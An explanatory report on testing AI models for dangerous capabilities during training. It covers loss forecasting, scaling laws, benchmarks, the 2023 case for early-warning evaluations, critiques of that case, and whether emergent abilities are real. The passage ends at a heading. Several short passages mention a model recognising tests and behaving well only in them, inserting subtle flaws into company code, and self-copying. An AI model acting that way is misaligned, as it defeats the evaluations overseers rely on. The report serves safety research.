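# Unexpected AI Capabilities and the Case for Early-Warning Testing During Training

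## How language models are trained and tested

An unexpected capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developers did not intend, predict or notice. Many are harmless or welcome. A few could do great damage, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer who discovers one of these after release has few good options. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers should look for dangerous abilities before, during and after training. An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to warn of such an ability while there is still time to act. Whether it succeeds depends on how developers build a model and what they can measure while building it.

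The models in this report are mostly large language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It calculates these probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Everything else the model does, from answering questions to operating a computer, comes from producing one token after another.

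### From a planned run to release

A large training run usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can last months, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). No developer can afford to find good settings by trial and error at full size, so a developer planning its largest model yet trains small versions first. For GPT-4, OpenAI used trial models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than the final one, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

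The next step is pretraining, which starts with random parameters. Software shows the model real text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this simple process as the main source of a model's intelligence and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing what it produced.

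During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Engineers keep checkpoints partly so that they don't lose the whole run to a crash. Each checkpoint is also a complete working model, weaker than the final one, that anyone with access can test.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training strengthens the tendencies that led to the high-scoring ones. The scores may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

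This last stage used to be a modest finishing step but is now a large training run of its own, with its own small trials. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. A model can therefore gain ability quickly during either pretraining or this later stage, and a developer who tests only during pretraining will miss whatever the later run adds.

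Before a model is released to the public, the developer's own staff usually use it, often to write code. Internal use already carries risk because the model acts on real systems. It can also reveal problems that formal tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that got past the company's existing pre-release tests and then appeared in limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model.

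Outside testers examine the model around the same time. Some are researchers with ordinary remote access, and others are auditors whom the developer asks to judge whether release is safe. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The developer then releases the model and continues to update it, and any update may change what the model can do.

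A test is possible at every one of these stages, but the later it comes, the less a bad result can change.

| Stage | What testers can examine | What a bad result can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs | Small experimental models and the previous generation | Whether to start the big run, at what size and on what data |
| Pretraining | Checkpoints, at regular intervals | Whether to pause the run or alter the method |
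| Post-training | Checkpoints that can now follow instructions and use tools | What further training and safeguards the model gets |
| Internal use | The nearly finished model and records of its work | Which staff and systems have access |
| Outside testing | The version meant for release | Whether, when and how to release |
| After release | The public model, again after each update | Access and safeguards, with the model already in use |

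The drawback of testing early is that the tester examines a different model from the one that will ship. An early warning is therefore always partly a forecast, and developers forecast training loss better than any other quantity.

### Training loss

Given the text "She poured the tea into the …", a model might assign "cup" a probability of 0.5, "pot" 0.2 and "mug" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. If the next token is "cup", the model's loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it is "mug", the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The loss would be zero if the model had given the correct token a probability of 1.

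Training loss is the average of this quantity over a long text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{the tokens before } x_i)$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11) / 3, or about 1.03. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity here is about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

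Loss is informative only when measured on text that was not in the training data. It also depends on which text is used and how the model splits it into tokens, so two companies' figures are directly comparable only if they measure loss in the same way. Loss describes only the pretrained model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning.

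### How loss falls with compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token. By that rule, training Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

As compute grows, loss falls smoothly, along a curve called a power law:

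$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

Here *C* is compute, *a* and *b* are positive numbers that researchers fit to the data, and *c* is a floor. The floor exists because text is not fully predictable. The sentence about tea could sensibly end with "cup" or "mug", and a model cannot reliably predict which one the writer chose, however much it is trained.

The example below uses the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.6, and measures compute in multiples of the smallest trial run. The developer has trained the first three models and wants to predict the result for the last.

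| Compute | Part that training can remove | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.600 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 1.394 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 1.231 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 1.101 (forecast) |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.998 (forecast) |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.206 and the next by 0.163, which is 0.79 times as much. If the pattern holds, the next two tenfold increases will lower it by 0.130 and 0.103, and the big run should finish at a loss of about 1.00. A pure power law, which leaves out the floor, predicts 0.95 when fitted through the runs at 1 and 100, which is too optimistic. Leaving out the floor can also cause large errors in practice. For six models of the Pythia family, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that doing so changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

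OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. It fitted the curve to its small models and, shortly after the run began, predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. The prediction used no partial results from the run and was highly accurate. Not all forecasts are this accurate. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected data on 485 pretrained models and found that such forecasts typically achieve an error of about 4% at best. Repeating the same training from different random parameters can change the result by up to 3.5%. Checkpoints from a run improve the forecast, and a developer can generally estimate the final loss from about a third of the way through.

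An error of 4% matters in the invented example because it amounts to 0.04, and the last tenfold increase in compute brought an improvement of only 0.10. Making up that difference would take nearly three times the compute.

The smooth curve also holds only for a fixed training recipe. Developers change their data and methods between generations, so progress over calendar time can speed up abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that, across 13 OpenAI models, loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

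Effective compute is the compute used in a training run, adjusted for better algorithms and data. It is meant to make runs with different training recipes comparable. If a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method counts as 4 × 10²⁵ operations with the old. Anyone tracking only raw compute would have missed much of the progress in 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that December that most Claude models released that year, including frontier models, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

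### From answers to a score

People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so they test it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers.

The simplest scoring rule is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. In MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the model gives the letter of the option it chooses. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Testers can score programming answers by running the code. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions, and its score is the share that work. GPT-4 scored 67%.

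A model's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Either 10% or 65% is a fair success rate to report, as long as the report states which measure it uses.

A model's benchmark score can change sharply while its loss barely changes, because loss averages over every token and most tokens have nothing to do with the task. In a text of 1,000 tokens, for example, a single token might be the answer to a sum. If the model's probability for that token rises from 0.01 to 0.99 and nothing else changes, the average loss falls by less than 0.005, which hardly anyone would notice. On a benchmark that tests the sum, the model's answer would go from wrong to right. This is one reason a particular ability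 may seem to jump while loss declines smoothly, though how often that happens is disputed.

Post-training further separates capability from loss. In 2023, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. But two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, and score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, according to Kaplan. That gap in capability opened after pretraining. The pattern is similar in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores at a fixed perplexity have risen about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. Loss may still be a useful safety measure, but it cannot replace testing a model's abilities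 directly.

### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues' list of such capabilities includes cyberattacks, weapons acquisition, manipulation and building new AI systems. Developers choose which capabilities to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

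Such an evaluation is a benchmark with unusual tasks. To test for cyberattack skills harmlessly, testers might set up a few simulated computers with no connection to the outside world, leave a known flaw in one of them, and hide a file containing a random string of letters on that machine. They give the model a command line and tell it to find the string. If it succeeds in three of twenty attempts, it scores 15%. The testers then repeat the test with harder networks, up to some that would take a human expert days, and compare the results with the level of skill that would worry them.

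The string is worthless and no real system is at risk, but the test requires the skills a real intruder would need. Tests for biological weapons have to differ more from the real task, since testers cannot let a model attempt it, so judging the danger from a score involves more guesswork. A low score can occur because the model lacks the ability, or because the testers failed at elicitation, which means bringing out an ability with the right prompts, tools or extra training.

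The exercise with the hidden file measures whether a model *can* break into a computer when told to, but not whether it *would* do so without being asked. Shevlane and colleagues call the first capability and the second propensity, and they call tests of propensity "alignment evaluations". A highly capable model that never misused its skill unprompted could still be dangerous in the hands of a criminal. Their rule of thumb is therefore to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims lead it to cause harm. The case for early-warning testing is therefore mainly about capability, and propensity matters chiefly where a model has taken harmful actions that nobody requested.

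## The 2023 argument for testing during training

Two texts from 2023 argued that developers should look for dangerous abilities while a model is still in training. Shevlane and colleagues published the first in May. Shevlane announced it in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), on the website of his employer, Google DeepMind, and wrote that developers must identify new abilities and risks "as early as possible". The second, published in July, was a white paper on regulating "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Three of its contributors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, summarised it for a wider audience in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

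The two texts are not independent, since Markus Anderljung worked on both and the white paper refers readers to the May paper for the details of testing. Both also had contributors from companies that build frontier models, and Anderljung and colleagues called it "healthy" to suspect bias for that reason. The May paper is mostly about how a developer should test, while the white paper is about what governments should require, up to and including licences.

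### The forerunner

Both texts start from an observation made a year earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), that a developer can predict a model's loss well and still have little idea what the model will be able to do. The paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than any particular day.

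The argument's clearest example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, a model that OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Anyone who tested only the small versions would have had no reason to think the largest could do three-digit addition.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict reoffending, an ability nobody had wanted. They showed the models a few solved examples, then short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a scoring system built for this purpose. The model also had a similar racial bias. When the descriptions mentioned race,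 it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The researchers thought nobody should use a language model for this. They ran the experiment because general training had produced the ability anyway, and it would have stayed hidden if nobody had tested for it.

It was unclear how often abilities jump, but in the team's experience jumps happened on a minority of tasks and were not especially rare. They asked whether any leading indicator predicts a jump and left the question open, although much of the 2023 argument depends on the answer.

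### The four premises

Neither text sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the one they share has four premises:

1. A general-purpose model can gain a dangerous ability that its developers neither sought nor predicted.
2. The ability can go unnoticed unless someone tests for it, and later techniques can add to it.
3. Once people use, steal or release the model, harm may come before anyone can correct the problem.
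4. Targeted tests can reveal the ability in time.

The conclusion is that developers should test before, during and after training, and again after release.

The first premise rests partly on how training works. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and nobody chooses which skills it picks up. Shevlane and colleagues concluded that a developer could end up with a model skilled in deception, cyberattacks or weapons design without trying to build one. The premise also rests on precedent, but the precedents were harmless. The white paper's examples of sudden improvement include unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and it states that no general-purpose model of the time appeared to be sufficiently dangerous. In 2023, the premise was therefore an extrapolation from harmless abilities to dangerous ones. This seems fair because training doesn't separate the two. For example,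 finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. But the extrapolation doesn't show how likely dangerous abilities are. Anderljung and colleagues called the probability for the next generation of models "ambiguous" and argued that it was high enough to justify regulation.

The second premise follows from the number of things people can ask a language model to do. No developer can test them all, so some abilities will become known only when somebody happens to try them. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, through better prompts, extra tools and further training.

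The third premise is the reason for urgency. A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. The white paper gives the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta shared the parameters only with researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Nobody can recall parameters once they have spread like that. The premise is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw it. In that case, the urgency depends on whether serious harm would come faster than the developer could react.

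A model can also be stolen before release, and the developer's staff may be using it long before the public does. The argument for testing therefore extends to the training run. In a footnote, the white paper suggests that governments might require tests partway through training, because a dangerous ability that appears mid-run could spread or grow stronger before anyone checks for it.

The fourth premise had the least behind it in 2023, and the argument does not work without it.

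### Three meanings of "unexpected"

Both texts move between three kinds of surprise that are worth keeping apart.

An ability is *unintended* if the developer never aimed for it, as with predicting who will reoffend. It is *unpredicted* if nobody foresaw it from earlier or smaller models, as with GPT-3's ability to add. It is *unnoticed* if the model already has it but the developer does not know. As an example of an unnoticed ability, Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, which had been around for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step.

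An ability can be unexpected in one of these ways without the others. The reoffending predictions were unintended, but they became more accurate as the models grew, so someone who measured them in small models might have anticipated them. A sudden jump in coding skill could be unpredicted, yet wanted by the developer and obvious on the first day.

Each kind of surprise supports a different part of the argument. If dangerous abilities can be unintended, a developer cannot avoid them simply by not trying to build them. Developers also need to examine the model itself, not just the plan for it, if such abilities can be unpredicted. Neither point shows that an ability will go unnoticed, which is what the claim that targeted tests are necessary depends on. The worry about release mostly depends on this too, since a developer that knew about a dangerous ability could hold the model back or guard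 it better.

If the only problem were that abilities go unnoticed, one thorough round of tests at the end of training would catch whatever tests can catch. The case for testing *during* training is stronger if abilities can also appear when nobody expected them, while the model is already exposed to theft or staff are already using it. The dispute over whether abilities really appear suddenly therefore mostly matters for deciding when to test and how far to trust a forecast. The white paper acknowledges the dispute and briefly defends sudden jumps in an appendix, but readers who reject that defence still have good reason to test a model before releasing it.

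An ability may be "unpredicted" because developers did not know *when* it would arrive or because they had not imagined it at all. Targeted tests can work in the first case. Shevlane and colleagues listed cyberattack skills in 2023, so testers could write tests for them without knowing which model would be the first to pass. But nobody can write a targeted test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues list unknown routes to harm among the limits of their proposal, and add that a highly capable model might itself find creative strategies that its testers had not considered.

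### The proposed procedure

Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers begin testing before a large training run, using weaker models, both those from previous runs and the experimental ones built to prepare for the next. The developer tests these models for dangerous abilities, tries to forecast the results for the planned model, and looks for anything that gets worse with scale. The forecast feeds into a risk assessment, which helps the developer decide whether to start the run.

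The white paper adds that developers should avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next. One way would be to limit a new model's compute to some multiple of the amount used for the largest model already known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. The white paper does not specify the multiple. If it were three, and compute rose in line with parameters, a developer would have had to build and test at least two models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the sizes at which GPT-3's ability to do addition took off.

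Once the training run is under way, researchers test checkpoints at regular intervals, though Shevlane and colleagues do not specify how often. The white paper suggests that a developer with a worrying forecast could test more often, or not start training until it has reached certain safety and security milestones.

A bad enough result should lead the developer to pause the run, or delay it if it has not begun. Shevlane and colleagues then describe three possible responses:

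- investigate why the dangerous ability appeared;
- change the training, for example the data, the tasks or the model's architecture;
- train a smaller or otherwise weaker model than planned.

They also considered what would make a pause bearable for a company. It should be able to move its idle computers to other projects at short notice, and should not promise customers or investors a release date for a particular model. They suggested that in a more mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

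The testing continues after training. Outside researchers and auditors examine the model, possibly for a minimum period set by regulation, and the developer then widens access gradually. Shevlane and colleagues thought even internal use might need tests first, particularly if the model was helping to write the company's code, where it might insert subtle flaws. After release, the developer watches what users discover and writes new tests in response. The white paper suggests repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for instance every three months, and before any large update.

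One reason to test unfinished models is that the finished model can be misleading. Shevlane and colleagues warn that results from the end of a long development process may reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned it for safety. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

### How much warning unpredictable abilities allow

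Testing is said to be necessary because abilities are unpredictable, yet the proposed procedure begins by trying to predict them. If an ability really cannot be extrapolated from small models, then testing small models gives no warning of it. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities emerge only at greater scale, and that this makes the analysis of smaller models "much harder". The white paper has the same problem. It recommends experiments on small models to predict what a large one will do, but its first appendix states that no rigorous method existed for determining in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous.

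The two positions are compatible only if the claim about unpredictability is fairly modest, namely that some abilities can be extrapolated, others cannot, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. On that reading, small models are still worth testing because early signs of a dangerous skill are a real warning, but the absence of those signs gives little reassurance that larger models will lack the skill.

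The best forecasting evidence available in 2023 fits this reading. Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve problems from the HumanEval programming benchmark, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the method worked only on problems that every small model in the analysis could solve at least once, given enough attempts, because it extrapolates the logarithm of the success rate, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI had therefore forecast the growth of an ability that the small models already had to some degree. Predicting the first appearance of a dangerous ability is harder, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities "remain hard to predict".

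The addition example also looks less hopeless on this view. The version with 13 billion parameters already got 8% of the sums right. A developer who had tested it before training the largest version would have known that the ability was starting to appear, though probably not that the next result would be 80%. So the gap between tests matters a great deal.

Early warning therefore depends mostly on checkpoints, which are much closer to the final model than a trial model with a thousandth of its compute. Suppose that a training run lasts 20 weeks, uses compute at a steady rate and is tested every week. By week 2 it has used a tenth of its final compute, so the 19 weekly tests from then to week 20 all fall within the last tenfold increase. Between week 19 and week 20, compute grows by only about 5%. If the success rate on a task needs a tenfold increase in compute to rise from 8% to 80%, testers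 will see it rising for months.

That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that abilities develop within one run much as they do across a series of finished models. Ganguli and colleagues note that researchers had also seen abrupt improvement while training a single model, a phenomenon called grokking, but only on algorithmic tasks. A test's usefulness depends on how the ability develops.

| How the ability develops | Smaller trial models | Checkpoints during the run |
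|---|---|---|
| It grows steadily with compute | Give warning before the run starts | Confirm or correct the forecast |
| It is absent in small models, then grows over many weeks of the run | Show nothing | Give warning partway through |
| It is absent in small models, then appears between two tests | Show nothing | Reveal it only once it has arrived |
| It is present, but testers do not know how to bring it out | Show nothing | Show nothing |

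A test that finds an ability already at a dangerous level does not, strictly speaking, give early warning. It is still useful because the developer can withhold the model from the public, but it is less useful against theft or internal use, which may already have happened.

Checkpoints also have a practical drawback, because the later a warning comes, the more money the developer has already spent. Anderljung and colleagues expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in compute. If a run costs $200 million and the warning comes in week 15 of 20, the developer has already spent $150 million. The developer keeps the checkpoint, but is probably under more pressure to explain away a bad result than at any earlier point.

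Regulators face the same unpredictability, since they have to decide which planned models to cover before anyone can test them. One option in the white paper is to cover every general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. The paper warns that a fixed threshold would become less effective as better algorithms produced more capable models with the same compute. Figures that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that this has happened. By his account, most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

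### Whether the tests could work

A test can reveal a dangerous ability in time only if the testers know what to look for, can get the model to show it, and get the result early enough to act on it. In 2023 nobody had shown that this was possible, and in a sense nobody could have. If no existing model was dangerous enough, as the white paper held, then testers had never had such an ability to find. They could show that current models failed their tests, but not yet that the tests would detect a dangerous model.

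The tests were new, though Shevlane and colleagues could point to some early work, including that of ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. The team examined whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. When it announced its first public report, ARC Evals said its purpose was to provide "early warnings" of dangerous abilities and called the work a "pilot study".

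ARC Evals judged it highly unlikely that casual users of the versions it had tested could get close to a level of ability that would cause concern, provided they could not fine-tune the models. But the results depended heavily on the prompts and on the scaffolding, the software that lets a model act in a series of steps, and the team saw many ways to improve both. It also found that a developer's fine-tuning could significantly raise the abilities being tested even when it was aimed at something else. A low score therefore partly reflected the testers' effort, and the developer's next round of training could make it out of date.

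The white paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% at least somewhat agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release. The survey is evidence that experts wanted these tests, not that the tests worked.

*AI governance challenges part 1*, a later critique from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, accepts that models have unexpected abilities but doubts that testing solves the problem. It argues that a test can prove that an ability is present but can hardly prove that it is absent. For example, if a tester tries a hundred scenarios to find out whether a model can lie, one lie proves that it can, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything users might do, a model that lied in 3% of cases would get through all hundred without lying about one time in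 twenty. Real tests are not random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that some of what a model can do comes to light only after a million people have it. His remark supports the claim that abilities go unnoticed, but it weakens the claim that a small team of testers will find them first.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They warned that a model able to recognise a test might deliberately behave well in it, and that developers might overtrust the results and release a risky model because it passed. Overtrust is the most serious limit for the argument, because it could make testing worse than no testing. A developer that would have been cautious without tests might not be cautious after a model passes weak ones.

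The proposed procedure can make this worse. If a developer changes the training every time a model fails a test, and stops as soon as one passes, it selects for models that pass. Some will pass because they lack the dangerous ability, and others because the changes altered only how they behave in that test. Shevlane and colleagues recommend fixing the underlying cause and keeping some tests private. Both should help, though a developer can't easily tell whether it has fixed a cause or only a symptom.

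Testing is still useful, since an imperfect test may catch something that would otherwise reach the public. The 2023 argument supported building such tests and finding out how well they worked, but it gave little reason to treat a pass as proof of safety. Shevlane himself wrote that evaluation is "not a panacea".

### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thought the argument failed for a different reason. His essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), began as a critical review of the white paper before its release, with its authors' cooperation. The white paper argues that because improvements can be unpredictable and hard to understand without intensive testing, rules that do not require enough testing before deployment may fail to prevent severe risks. Howard called this a "non-sequitur". He argued that developing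 a model cannot be harmful, because a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and can do no harm until someone uses it. He thought governments should instead regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and secure places where an attacker could do damage, such as chemical laboratories. In a footnote, he softened the claim a little, saying that developers should still consider ethics and impact but need not ensure safety at the point of development.

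This does not answer the sentence he quotes. The sentence is about testing before *deployment*, which is when use begins. Someone who believes that all harm comes from use therefore has good reason to want a test just before it.

The objection is stronger against testing during training, when nobody outside the company is using the model. The white paper's answer is that models can be stolen before release and that staff often use them early. Much of the support for this comes from Howard himself, who writes that models are trivially easy to copy and expects people to obtain them through blackmail, bribery and theft. If he is right, the danger begins as soon as the model file exists, so it makes sense to find out what the model can do before then.

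He is more convincing when he argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, since people can always use a pen, a computer or a language model for a bad purpose. But a dangerous capability evaluation does not have to guarantee safety. The white paper treats an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. That increase would probably be small for a pen, and testers can at least try to measure it for a language model.

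Howard worried most about power. He argued that if only a few companies have full access to the strongest models, they gain an advantage that the rest of society cannot check, and he preferred to let many people study open models and build defences against them. The four premises do not address this concern, because they cover what developers should find out, not who should have access. His alternative also helps with one of the problems that the 2023 authors raised, since a large and varied public will discover abilities that a company's testers miss, but it does so after release, when nobody can take the model back. Which approach is safer depends on how much a small group of testers can find before release, and how much damage an ability could do after release, before defenders catch up.

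## Are sudden abilities real or an artifact of measurement?

How much warning frequent tests can give depends on whether abilities grow gradually or appear all at once. Researchers have debated since 2022 which pattern is more common, and the October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes whether new abilities appear suddenly as contested.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

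Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level.

Wei and colleagues used published results for families of models, each family trained in several sizes. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which testers give a model a few solved examples followed by a new problem, with no further training. Wei and colleagues plotted each model's score against its training compute and looked for the point where scores rose above chance.

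| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The Word in Context test asks a model to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. A version of Google's PaLM later succeeded without the redesign they had proposed. It used almost nine times as much compute as PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, which had failed. Failure at one size was therefore poor evidence that a larger model would fail, even though experts had a plausible explanation for the failure.

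The graphs had few points, however. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a fourteenfold gap in compute. The gaps were wider for two other model families whose MMLU scores jumped. The largest Gopher model used 43 times as much compute as the next largest, and the largest Chinchilla model used 66 times as much. With gaps this wide, the graphs could not show whether a score rose steadily or suddenly between two models.

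The scale at which an ability appeared also varied between model families. LaMDA, another Google family, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its arithmetic scores rose from near zero. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where larger models trained with more compute had not, possibly because its training data were better.

Those 14 tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. For the paper, two researchers sorted 210 of the tasks by hand into those where performance jumped, those where it improved smoothly and those that no model could do. They found no clear pattern by subject, so a tester could not have used a task's subject to predict whether performance would jump. Arithmetic is the best-known example of a jump, yet a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks jumped.

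### How a smooth trend can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the models' outputs improve smoothly and the researcher's scoring rule creates the jump. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, but thought it at best an incomplete explanation.

The argument starts from the smooth fall of loss with scale. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters has an average loss per token of

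$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where *a* and *c* are positive constants. By the definition of loss, the chance of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

Now suppose that an answer is *n* tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent of one another, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p(N)^n = e^{-n\,\ell(N)}$$

$$\text{average number of wrong tokens} \approx n\,(1 - p(N))$$

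The number of wrong tokens and accuracy are both measured on the same outputs. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the error rate per token. Accuracy requires all *n* tokens to be right, so it stays near zero until the loss per token falls to a few times 1/*n*. Accuracy is 5% at a loss of 3/*n* and 37% at a loss of 1/*n*.

The same arithmetic applies to steps in a task. One example is a task with 30 steps, all of which have to be right, and a test with 200 questions.

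| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected successes in 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9 | 0.002% | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.12% | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% | 43 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% | 148 |

Gradual improvement can look sudden when a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer. Suppose each answer takes 30 steps, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 70% to 90% eliminates two-thirds of its mistakes, but its test score only rises from almost zero to about 4%. Raising accuracy to 99% then takes the score to about 74%.

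The small number of questions on the test makes the jump look sharper. With 200 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.5%. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time gets only about one full answer in 44,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero, the same as a model that gets every step wrong. At 80% per step, it would still score zero 78% of the time. A tester who measured the model at each accuracy in the table would probably record 0%, 0%, 4%, 21% and 74%, and might well conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

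GPT-3's addition scores are consistent with this explanation. In the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy is proportional to the loss per token, whatever the length of the answer. That logarithm is 2.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which got 8% of three-digit sums right, and 0.22 for the 175-billion-parameter version, which got 80%. The loss on these sums would therefore have fallen about elevenfold while the model grew about thirteenfold. Extending the same power law to smaller models gives an accuracy of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, consistent with the reported scores below 1%, and one correct sum in about 57,000 at 2.7 billion.

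This check is weak because any two scores fit some power law. Still, a single smooth curve can rise from 0.6% to 80%. A tester with only the small versions would have needed an enormous test to find the curve.

### Testing the explanation

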